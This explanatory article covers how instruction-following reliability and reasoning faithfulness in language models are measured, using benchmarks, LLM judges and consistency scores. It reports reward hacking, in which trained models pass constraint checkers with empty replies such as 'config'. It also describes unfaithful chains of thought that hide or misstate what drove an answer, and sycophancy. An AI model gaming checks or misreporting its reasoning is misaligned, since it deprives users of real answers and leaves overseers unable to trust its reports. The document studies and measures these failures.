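# Measuring Instruction-Following Reliability and Reasoning Faithfulness in Language Models

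## What is being measured, and the terms used

Instruction-following reliability and reasoning faithfulness are two properties that researchers measure in language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model produces text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. Instruction following means producing a reply or an action that meets the requirements stated in the request. Reliability means doing this consistently across repeated runs, rewordings and changed conditions. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and faithfulness is the degree to which that reasoning reflects what actually led to the answer.

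People who use a model usually want it to follow instructions and want to be able to find out why it acted as it did. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other, so each needs its own tests.

### Prompts, agents and reasoning models

A prompt is the text that a model receives. In most products it has at least two parts. The organisation running the product writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies to every conversation and that users normally don't see. The user then adds a message.

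In an invented example, a hospital sets up an assistant to answer patients' messages, and its system prompt tells it to reply in under 150 words and never state a dose of any medicine. Each of these rules is a constraint, meaning one checkable requirement within an instruction. If a patient asks how much paracetamol she can take, a 90-word reply that refers her to the leaflet and the pharmacist meets both constraints, while a 60-word reply that gives a dose in milligrams meets only the word limit.

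An agent is a model that can act as well as write, using tools provided by the software around it. OpenAI's developer documentation lists an agent's parts as its instructions, model, tools and local context. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* gives a small example of tool use. A user asks about the weather in Paris, the model writes a request to a weather tool, the software returns "20°C, sunny", and the model turns that into a reply. The hospital assistant only writes messages. If it had access to the appointment book, it would be an agent and could make wrong bookings as well as write wrong sentences.

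A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before or alongside its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle whose legs measure 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically writes that it needs the third side, adds the squares of the legs to get 169, takes the square root to get 13, and sums the three sides to get 30 cm. A user can prompt a model to write this text by adding "think step by step". A reasoning model writes it without being asked, often at length. A single problem can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*.

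Users often don't see this text. Anthropic shows only a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. On its newer models, the default setting hides even the summary. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary on request; its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason. Google describes its "thought summaries" as synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts. However, most models and providers do return the reasoning, according to *Reasoning Tokens*, the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models.

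Summaries of a model's reasoning make faithfulness harder to test. If a summary leaves out a factor that influenced the answer, an outside tester can't tell whether the reasoning model omitted it or the summarising model did.

### Average accuracy and reliability

An accuracy score is usually an average, the share of a model's attempts that pass. It doesn't show how the failures are spread across tasks. Suppose the hospital sends 100 patient messages, ten times each, to two candidate assistants, and each assistant breaks a rule in 100 of its 1,000 replies, for a score of 90%. Candidate A breaks a rule every time on ten of the messages and never on the other 90, while Candidate B breaks a rule once on every message. Replies to the same message can vary like this because the software usually picks tokens partly at random.

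The hospital can use A. It can look at the ten bad messages, perhaps find that they all concern children's medicines, and send messages of that kind to a nurse. But it can't safely give B any kind of message. Two scores capture this difference. pass^k is the probability that a model succeeds on all of k independent runs of the same task, and reliable@k gives credit only when a model passes all k closely related versions of a prompt.

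Some failures don't show in any single reply. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the point with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to shift its answers towards what the user seems to believe. Each answer may look coherent by itself, and the fault appears only when someone compares answers to the same question from users with different views. They propose scoring related replies together, with a function that in its basic form is

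$$\phi = \mathbb{1}[R \rightarrow S] - 1$$

R is a relation between the prompts, and S is the relation that should hold between the replies when R holds. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 0 if R holds and S fails, and 1 otherwise, so φ is −1 for an inconsistent set of replies and 0 for a consistent one. In the hospital example, R could be "two patients ask the same question, but one adds that her daughter is a nurse", and S could be "both replies withhold the dose or both state it".

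An assistant that states the dose every time gets a perfect consistency score, so each reply also needs an ordinary check. Pres and colleagues see a similar problem in training, where a model could satisfy φ by giving uselessly cautious replies. They suggest training for consistency jointly with the usual objectives.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A convincing explanation can be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Later papers still cite this distinction. The paper discusses machine explanations in general, and one of its examples is a system in which a separate component, trained on written explanations, produces a text for each of the model's decisions. The component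 learns what explanations sound like, but nothing in its training ties its text to how the model decided.

Jacovi and Goldberg worried about people who act on the explanation. For example, a judge might read a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and take the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because an implausible one would at least make the judge cautious.

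Usefulness is another separate quality, and Sun (2026) treats it as one in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calling it utility. Jacovi and Goldberg show why it is separate with an imaginary system that highlights the words it claims were important. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and they make better decisions, even though every highlight is false as an account of what the model did.

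Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this that a test of an explanation's faithfulness must not use people's opinions of its quality. People need the explanation because they can't see how the model reached its decision, so they can only rate how convincing it looks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a 2026 paper, calls for a check that could refute the explanation. One such check randomises the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. If an explanation method's output stays the same afterwards, the method was not explaining anything about the model.

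Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against yes-or-no verdicts on faithfulness. An explanation only approximates the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find a case where the two differ. They preferred to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs. For example, the hospital assistant's reasoning might be a good guide to its replies about appointments but a poor one to its replies about medicines.

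### Three claims that "faithful" can make

"Reflects the true reasoning process" can still mean different things. One is disclosure, meaning that the text names the factors that changed the answer. Another is dependence, meaning that the answer depends on the text. The most demanding claim is that the text matches the model's internal computation.

To test disclosure, a researcher changes the prompt and, if the answer changes, checks whether the reasoning mentions the cause. Suppose the patient adds that her daughter is a nurse and says it's fine to tell her the amount, and the assistant then states a dose that it otherwise withholds. If the reasoning doesn't mention the added sentence, it has omitted a cause of the answer. Pres and colleagues describe a test that starts from the reasoning. The researcher changes whatever the reasoning presented as decisive, then checks whether the model's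 behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. This test catches causes that the model cited but that had no effect.

Researchers disagree about how much an omission proves. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a missing mention may show only that the text is incomplete. A model's computation runs in parallel across a large network, so putting it into sentences has to lose something. Barez and colleagues agree that a chain of thought need not report every internal step, but they require it to identify all the causally important factors. The two papers therefore disagree about which factors a compressed account may leave out, which is a narrower dispute than their titles suggest. If one sentence about a daughter changes a model's answer from a refusal to a dose, leaving that sentence out of the chain of thought seems to be more than compression.

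To test whether an answer depends on the stated reasoning, a researcher changes the reasoning and keeps the prompt the same. Barez and colleagues consider a step irrelevant if replacing it with its logical negation leaves the answer unchanged. In the hospital's case, the tester changes "the rules forbid stating a dose" to "the rules allow stating a dose" and lets the model finish from there. If the reply still withholds the dose, the original sentence did not affect it. The triangle example from Barez and colleagues shows that even sensible steps can have no effect on the answer. When the prompt includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may write the same correct steps as before, copy 32 into the last one, and answer 32 cm without mentioning where the figure came from.

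A model's answer can depend on its chain of thought even if that text doesn't disclose what influenced the answer. The remark about the daughter might lead the assistant to write "this patient has support at home, so a figure is safe", and the dose might then follow from that sentence, although the text never mentions the remark. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) treats disclosure and dependence as separate questions. It also examines which steps affected the answer, because showing that the answer depends on the chain of thought as a whole doesn't settle this.

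Neither test can show whether an explanation matches the model's internal computation, because that requires looking inside the model. Barez and colleagues recount a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. Part of the computation resembled a lookup table, with an internal feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model for its method, its answer described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The sum was right and the description was coherent, so someone reading only the text would have had no reason to doubt the description.

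Internal tests differ in what they compare. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between how information moves through the model's internal states and how the visible text gradually expresses it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, look for internal concepts that are active both when the model answers directly and when it reasons in writing. They then remove the shared concepts and measure the drop in the probability of the answer (Δp). The removal matters because a concept can be active in both cases and still contribute nothing to the answer.

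Correct reasoning is separate from all of these. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake, writes it down and bases its answer on it has accurately reported its reasoning. Barez and colleagues are slightly inconsistent on this point. They list soundness, meaning correct reasoning, as one of four requirements and say it isn't strict because the model can itself reason wrongly, but then call the four jointly necessary. The looser reading is better, because under the strict one no model could faithfully report a mistake.

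The tests measure different things, so passing one doesn't show that a model would pass another. Sun advises researchers to use the existing measures as a set rather than interchangeably.

### Obeying the rules and reporting the reasons

A model may or may not follow an instruction, and its stated reasoning may or may not be faithful, so there are four possible combinations. In the table, the patient has asked about paracetamol and mentioned her daughter. A tester then deletes parts of the prompt to find out which ones affected the reply.

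| | The reasoning gives the real cause | The reasoning gives a false cause |
|---|---|---|
| **The reply withholds the dose** | The model writes that the rules forbid doses. When the tester deletes the rule, the reply states one. | The model writes that the rules forbid doses. When the tester deletes the rule, the reply still withholds it: the word "paracetamol" was enough to trigger a refusal. |
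| **The reply states the dose** | The model writes that the rules forbid doses but that the daughter is a nurse, so it will make an exception. When the tester deletes the daughter, the dose disappears. | The model writes that the rule covers only prescription medicines. When the tester deletes the daughter, the dose disappears. |

Checking the replies catches both cases in the bottom row but can't tell them apart. They are equally bad for the patient, but false reasoning is worse for the hospital because it leads staff to rewrite a rule that was never the problem, while honest reasoning shows them what to fix.

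The top right case is the easiest to miss because the reply is correct and the reasoning is what the hospital hoped to read. The problem appears when a patient later asks about a medicine whose name doesn't trigger a refusal, and the rule has no effect on the model's reply. Testing by removing only the rule or only the medicine's name can be misleading. If each were enough to cause a refusal, the model would still refuse after either was removed, and the tester would have to remove both to see their effect.

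### LLM judges and their errors

A short script can count words. Deciding whether a reply states a dose is harder, because "take two of the usual tablets" contains no figure in milligrams. Evaluators often give such questions to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge receives the text and a written description of what to look for, and returns a verdict.

Searching for set phrases takes less work than using a judge, but the two methods can measure different things. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, separates mention from dependence. A phrase search detects whether the reasoning refers to a factor, while a judge can assess whether the reasoning treats it as a reason for the answer. If the hospital assistant writes "the patient says her daughter is a nurse" and never returns to it, the search counts this as a disclosure,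 but a strict judge does not.

The question evaluators ask the judge matters as much. *FaithCoT-Bench*, a set of tests from 2025, instructs a judge model acting as a "Faithfulness Auditor" to decide whether a chain of thought reflects the tested model's internal reasoning, and to keep that separate from whether the steps are correct. Keeping the two separate is sound advice, but Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies to the first judgment, because a judge that reads only the text can't see the model's internal reasoning any better than a person can. A judge is more reliable on a narrow question, such as whether the reasoning cites the daughter as a reason, once a separate comparison of prompts has established that her presence in the prompt changed the answer.

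Judges can miss real cases and flag non-cases, so two rates describe their accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the judge flags, and the true negative rate is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The same rates apply to a monitor, which is a person or model that reads another model's output to detect a specified behaviour. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can detect that behaviour, and measures of it are based on these two rates.

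Suppose that 50 of the assistant's 1,000 replies state a dose. The judge flags 45 of them, a true positive rate of 90%, and correctly passes 931 of the other 950, a true negative rate of 98%. Even with these high rates, 19 of the 64 replies it flags, about 30%, are false alarms. Counting its flags would give the assistant a failure rate of 6.4%, when the real rate is 5%. The judge's verdicts are right for 97.6% of the replies, but a judge that never flagged anything would still be right for 95% of them, with a true positive rate of zero.

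## Checking whether a single reply followed its instructions

A program gives the same result every time it checks a given reply, so many tests of instruction following contain only constraints that a program can check. Other tests use an LLM judge to cover requirements such as a reassuring tone.

### Constraints that code can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which became the most popular test of this kind. Its 541 prompts draw on 25 types of constraint. Some limit length ("at most N words"), while others control wording (no commas, or a keyword used N times) or layout (everything in capitals, or a postscript at the end).

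To build IFEval's prompts, the researchers added one to three constraints at random to simple requests such as "write an essay." They used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to vary the phrasing, then checked every prompt by hand. Because they removed the contradictions, IFEval doesn't test what a model does when its instructions conflict.

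Each constraint type has a program that returns pass or fail. The strict check runs this program on the reply exactly as the model wrote it. The loose check runs it on eight versions of the reply and passes the constraint if any version passes:

$$\text{pass}_{\text{loose}}(y, c) = \max_{t=1,\dots,8} \text{pass}(T_t(y), c)$$

Here y is the reply, c is the constraint and T is an edit. The three basic edits strip the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, delete the first line, and delete the last line. Every combination of these edits, plus the unedited reply, gives eight versions to check. The edits help because models often open with a line like "Sure, here it is:", which can make an otherwise correct reply fail.

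Suppose the hospital's system prompt has three rules that a program can check. Replies must stay under 150 words, must not contain "mg", and must end with the exact sentence "Ask your pharmacist if unsure." The assistant writes a 156-word reply. Its first line is the ten-word sentence "Thank you for getting in touch with the hospital today." The reply doesn't contain "mg", and it ends with the required sentence in bold.

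| Rule | Strict check | Loose check | Sensible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 150 words | Fail (156 words) | Pass (146 without the first line) | Fail |
| No "mg" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Exact closing sentence | Fail (the text ends in asterisks) | Pass (without the asterisks) | Pass |

The strict check wrongly fails the reply on its closing sentence, and the loose check wrongly passes it on length. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error and offer the loose score to complement the strict one.

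IFEval also counts passes in two ways. The instruction-level score is the share of all instructions met, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts on which the model met every instruction. Under the strict check, the hospital's reply meets one instruction out of three and fails the prompt. Under the loose check, it meets all three and passes. GPT-4's scores in 2023 ranged from 76.9% (strict, prompt-level) to 85.4% (loose, instruction-level) on the same replies, so an IFEval figure means little unless the developer says which of the four scores it is.

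### How constraints compound

The prompt-level score is the lower one because a single miss fails the whole prompt. If a model meets each constraint with probability q, and its failures are independent, it meets all k constraints with probability

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ met}) = q^k$$

If a model meets each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet five constraints together in 77% of replies and ten together in 60%. To meet all ten in 95% of replies, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% on each.

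Independence is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the failures all fell on the same replies, perhaps because a few patients send long and confusing messages, the model would meet all ten constraints 95% of the time. If no two failures fell on the same reply, it would do so only 50% of the time. The hospital can't work out from a per-constraint average where its assistant falls in that range, so it has to count the replies that meet all ten constraints.

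### New constraints, and training against the checker

Scores on IFEval are now close to the maximum. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 95.9% for GPT-5, but this fell by 18.3% in relative terms when the model had to pass ten variants of each prompt.

A high score could also mean that models have learned IFEval's 25 constraint types without learning to follow constraints in general. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test this, with 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types. One constraint requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. The constraints are added to requests from real chatbot conversations that the researchers had not released publicly. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet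 scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to the older test. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because they also chose hard constraints on purpose, and keeping a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions is harder than leaving out commas. One of their training experiments is better evidence. They trained models on IFEval's constraint types but with different numbers, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. These models consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's own range, so what they learned evidently didn't carry over in full to the new numbers. Pyatkin and colleagues also point out that the developers of Nemotron-4 340B reported generating training data from IFEval's list of constraints.

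Researchers can also use a checker to train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several replies to each prompt, the checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones. The score of an earlier checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, including a rise from 7% to 48% on IFBench's word-level constraints. The model had never trained on IFBench's constraints, so it hadn't simply memorised them.

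Although the model became better at meeting constraints, its score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge to rate the overall quality of replies, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

### Rubrics for requirements that code can't check

Searching for "mg" is a poor check of the hospital's rule against stating a dose, because a reply that gives the dose in tablets passes. For requirements like this, evaluators write a rubric, a list of yes/no questions about the reply, and an LLM judge answers each one.

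Say a patient writes that she is 82, asks whether paracetamol is safe with her blood pressure tablets, and wants a simple answer. A rubric for the reply might ask:

- Does it address taking paracetamol together with blood pressure tablets?
- Does it avoid stating a dose, in figures or in words?
- Would a reader with no medical training understand it?
- Does it refer her to the leaflet or the pharmacist?

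Unlike an overall mark out of ten, the answers show which requirement the reply failed to meet. But the judge checks only the requirements in the rubric. Without the first question, a reply that didn't mention blood pressure could pass.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,645 conversations with prompts and rubrics written by human experts. The same expert wrote a prompt and its rubric of up to 20 questions, and other people then reviewed the rubric. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, answers each question separately, and a reply passes only if every answer is yes. GPT-5 had the highest average, 77.9%. It passed 86.9% of the single-message requests but 72.8% of the conversations that tested whether it followed a system prompt, which had nearly ten questions each. The experts kept only prompts that a model had failed, so these scores probably understate how well models do on ordinary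 requests.

All of this depends on the judge answering correctly. Raw agreement with people can flatter it, because two judges who each said yes at random 90% of the time would still agree on 82% of replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

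In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour by AI systems, the judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of verdicts (κ = 0.71), while the annotators agreed with each other on 88.9% (κ = 0.76). *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89.3% agreement between judge and humans (κ = 0.76) on 664 rubric questions about reasoning tasks. Neither paper tests instruction following, but the judge's job is much the same. Human agreement is a useful comparison because people also disagree about whether an answer is "simple", and no judge can match all of them.

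The judges do much worse on difficult questions. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,486 rubric questions about instruction following and measured each judge's balanced accuracy, the mean of its true positive and true negative rates. Guessing scores 50% on this measure. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as a judge, scored 84.4% on the easier questions and 56.0% on the harder ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% on the harder questions, where o3 did best with 84.8%.

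The researchers gave their questions to four judge models and discarded every question on which all four agreed at the first pass. The "hard" set contains the questions on which the four still disagreed after a second pass, so GPT-4o's 56% error rate on that set doesn't apply to everyday grading. The reference answers for the hard set came from two models, one of them o3, which may account for part of o3's lead. On a sample from both sets, the reference answers matched human verdicts 85% of the time.

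Pan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when they were given one question at a time rather than a whole checklist, and when they wrote out their reasoning first. Both changes are easy to make, though asking each question separately means running the judge more often.

Judges can also be consistently too strict or too lenient. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), human experts and three LLM judges assessed research plans. When the experts said a plan failed a rubric question, the judges agreed 89–98% of the time. Overall, the judges were stricter than the experts, probably because they gave less credit for partly met requirements. A judge like that would give the hospital's staff many false alarms but miss few real failures.

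### Several constraints in one conversation

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of grading. Its verifiable split has 1,245 tasks, each with one to three constraints from IFBench that a program checks. The simulated user states these constraints at different points in a conversation of four to ten user messages. Only the final reply is graded, and it must satisfy all the constraints. The rubric split has 1,471 tasks modelled on AdvancedIF, with a median of six questions per task.

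The researchers tested 14 models. On the verifiable split, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, meeting every constraint on 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. On the rubric split, scores ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The researchers did not test any proprietary OpenAI model or Claude Opus 5, so the current best scores may be higher.

The ranking also compares proprietary models that reasoned before answering with open models, most of which ran with reasoning switched off. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on the verifiable split from 22.3% to 37.6%, which would have put it second. The rubric split contains only tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once in up to eight attempts, which may have helped it rank first.

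Some replies fail over very small details. One task required the last word of each sentence to become the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", and the program marked the reply as a failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed a rubric task in a way that would bother a user more. Under its system prompt, its knowledge of social media trends stopped in early 2023, and it was supposed to admit this when asked about later trends. When the user asked what was popular in June 2024, the model presented its advice as the very latest.

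Models met constraints from the first message about as often as constraints from just before the final reply, so forgetting early instructions was not the main problem. Longer conversations within the four-to-ten range also made no detectable difference. The pass rate fell as the number of constraints rose, from an average of 33.4% on tasks with one constraint to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, although models met each individual constraint about as often in all three cases.

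These results also test the assumption that failures are independent. Every model did better than $q^k$ predicts, by about 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 60.5% of the individual constraints in three-constraint tasks. If its failures were independent, it would have passed 22% of those tasks, but it passed 31.6%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to some tasks in which every constraint is hard to meet. The 77% and 60% figures above are therefore probably somewhat too low for a real model, but the pass rate still falls steeply as constraints are added.

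On the rubric split, Xu and colleagues ran three judges on identical replies. Averaged over the 14 models, the pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on about 94–96% of questions, but most replies pass most questions, so much of that agreement could arise by chance. Cohen's κ, which corrects for this, was only 0.53 to 0.64. The judges answered all of a task's questions at once, which Pan and colleagues found less accurate. All three judges ranked the models almost identically, so a rubric score can show that one model follows instructions better than another. But the pass rate itself depends on the judge, so a figure like 70% is only meaningful if the judge is named. This is a serious limit for the hospital, which needs to know how often its assistant breaks a rule.

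### Passing the check without answering the request

A reply consisting only of "Ask your pharmacist if unsure." passes all three of the hospital's code checks without answering anything. It is short, doesn't contain "mg", and ends with the required sentence.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) looked for replies like this from leading models. They gave models IFBench requests with and without the added constraint. A program checked the constraint, and three LLM judges rated from 1 to 10 how well each reply answered the underlying request. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. The judges rated DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request 9.33. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The program passed this reply, but the judges rated it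 2.00.

Quality can fall because a model is gaming the test or because the constraint itself makes a good answer harder to write. A recipe that never repeats a word, for example, will be bad no matter who writes it. The training experiments in the same paper help to distinguish these two explanations.

Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on about 95,000 prompts, rewarding each reply for the fraction of constraints it met. On IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while average quality, now rated by GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. This is reward hacking, in which training raises the measured score in a way that defeats its purpose. Asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, one trained model answered "config". Before training, the model had met the same constraint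 with a sensible explanation that scored 7 for quality.

That pattern was general. On prompts where a model passed the constraint check both before and after training, quality fell by an average of 1.26 points. Meeting the constraint doesn't explain this drop, since the untrained model had also met it and written a better answer. Where training turned a fail into a pass, quality fell by 2.05 points. The ratings come from an LLM judge and include its errors, but the replies also changed measurably. The smallest model's average reply shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

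Something similar may have happened in OLMo 3, a publicly released family of models. In all three pairs the researchers compared, the model satisfied more constraints after reinforcement learning than before, but its answers were worse. The training also included other tasks, so the constraint checkers may not be the only cause.

One remedy is to reward good answers as well. Pyatkin and colleagues noticed the same problem and added a second model that scored each reply for general quality. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score back to 31.6 but lowered the IFBench score from 44.6% to 30%, not far above where it started.

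Yoon and colleagues avoid a second model. They start from Bayes' rule, with x as the request, c as the constraints and y as the reply:

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor is the probability that the reply satisfies the constraints, which the program checks. The second is the probability of the reply given the request alone, which the usual reward leaves out. The reply "config" scores high on the first factor and very low on the second, because almost nobody would answer a request to explain some code that way.

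Rewarding the second factor directly didn't work. The smallest model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is highly predictable, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The researchers' method, CALIF, therefore sets a range for a reply's average log-probability per token, given the request alone. Before training, the original model writes one reply to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone, and their values become the lower and upper ends of the range, respectively. During training, a reply that satisfies at least one constraint receives a small bonus if its value is inside the range, only the ordinary reward if it is below, and no reward if it is above.

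Across the five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64%, while quality barely changed, ending at 4.59. Training on the checker alone raised constraint satisfaction more than twice as much, but part of that gain came from replies like "config".

Evaluators have an easier job than trainers because they only need to grade the answer in addition to checking the constraints, but some check only the constraints. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone. The hospital could catch the one-sentence reply by adding one rubric question on whether the reply answers what the patient wanted to know.

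## Repeating and rewording the same request

Patients will ask the hospital's assistant about paracetamol many times a day, in different words. One good reply doesn't guarantee another, even if the next patient sends the same message. Evaluators therefore run a prompt several times, or write several versions of it, and score the replies together.

### One success or all successes

Two scores with nearly identical names treat repeated runs in opposite ways. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a model has probability p of succeeding at a task in a single run, its scores on that task are

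$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. With k = 1, both are the ordinary success rate.

pass@k is common in tests of code writing. A programmer can have a model write eight versions of a function, run them all against automatic tests and keep one that passes, so the failures cost little. But a patient receives one reply and acts on it. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for work like this, where every customer needs the right outcome.

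One of the hospital's two candidate assistants, A, broke a rule on the same ten messages out of 100 every time, while the other, B, had failures spread evenly across the messages. Repeating the messages doesn't change A's results, so its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 90%. If B has a 90% chance of following the rules on any message, its pass@8 is almost exactly 100%, but its pass^8 is only 43%. A hospital that chose by pass@8 would pick B, even though it couldn't use B safely.

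Nobody knows p in practice, so evaluators run each task n times and count the successes, c. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k with

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

This is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. If B passes nine of ten runs on some message and k is eight, there are 45 possible groups, and nine of them leave out the failed run, so the message scores 20%. With a 90% success rate, B would pass all ten runs on about 35% of messages, each of which scores 100%, and the average over many messages is 43%.

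A real model can fall anywhere between A and B. *PrefPO* (2026), a paper on rewriting prompts automatically, ran GPT-4o 20 times on each of IFEval's 541 prompts. GPT-4o failed at least once on 148 prompts and passed all 20 runs on the other 73%. Its average score was 81.3%. If it had had an 81.3% chance of passing each prompt, it would have passed all 20 runs on under 2% of them. GPT-4o was therefore much more like A, with its failures concentrated on about a quarter of the prompts.

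Those 148 prompts were hard for GPT-4o, which scored 39.9% on them, but most were possible to follow. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored only 11.1 and 10.2 percentage points lower on them than on the full test.

The score also depends on k. A model that passes a prompt 95% of the time will pass 20 runs in a row only 36% of the time, so its pass^20 score is much lower than its pass^3 score.

### Outcome consistency

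pass^k falls when a model is unsteady, but also when it is steadily wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted a score for steadiness alone. They call it outcome consistency:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[(2\hat{p} - 1)^2\right]$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, and the overall score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. In the researchers' example, an airline agent approves the same refund request three times out of five, which scores 0.04.

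| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 90% | almost 100% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

An assistant that stated a dose to every patient would also get an outcome consistency of 1, so the score means little without an accuracy figure. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, uses a different ratio, pass^3 divided by the average success rate. Candidate A scores 1 on this and Candidate B scores 0.81. The ratio is undefined for an assistant that always fails, because it would be zero divided by zero.

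Outcome consistency also depends on the number of runs. With K independent runs of a task, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(2\hat{p}-1)^2\right] = (2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

With five runs, B would average 0.71 instead of 0.64, and a model that succeeded half the time at random would average 0.2 instead of 0. Rabanser and colleagues ran every model five times, so they can compare their models with each other but not with a model that someone else ran 20 times.

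Their preprint contained a more serious error. The formula divided one kind of variance by another, and with five runs the ratio came to 1.25 on every task with mixed results. The formula subtracted this ratio from 1 and set the negative result to zero, so a task with four successes out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers explain the mistake and thank four readers who reported it. The preprint's outcome-consistency figures are too low, and the corrected version, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, is the one to quote.

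### Whole conversations, and a faulty answer key

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench to test agents on customer service tasks. It has 115 tasks set at a retailer and 50 at an airline. The agent can look up and change records in the company's database, and it must follow a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, using instructions the agent can't see.

In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. Under the policy and her instructions, the only correct outcome is to return the bottle. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database contains exactly this change and that the agent's messages included both amounts.

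The agent and the customer can use any wording that reaches that outcome. The simulated customer phrases things differently on each run, so pass^k on τ-bench measures how reliably an agent handles rewording as well as repetition. The program can miss a broken rule. The policy requires the agent to ask the customer to confirm the return before processing it, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could skip this step and still pass.

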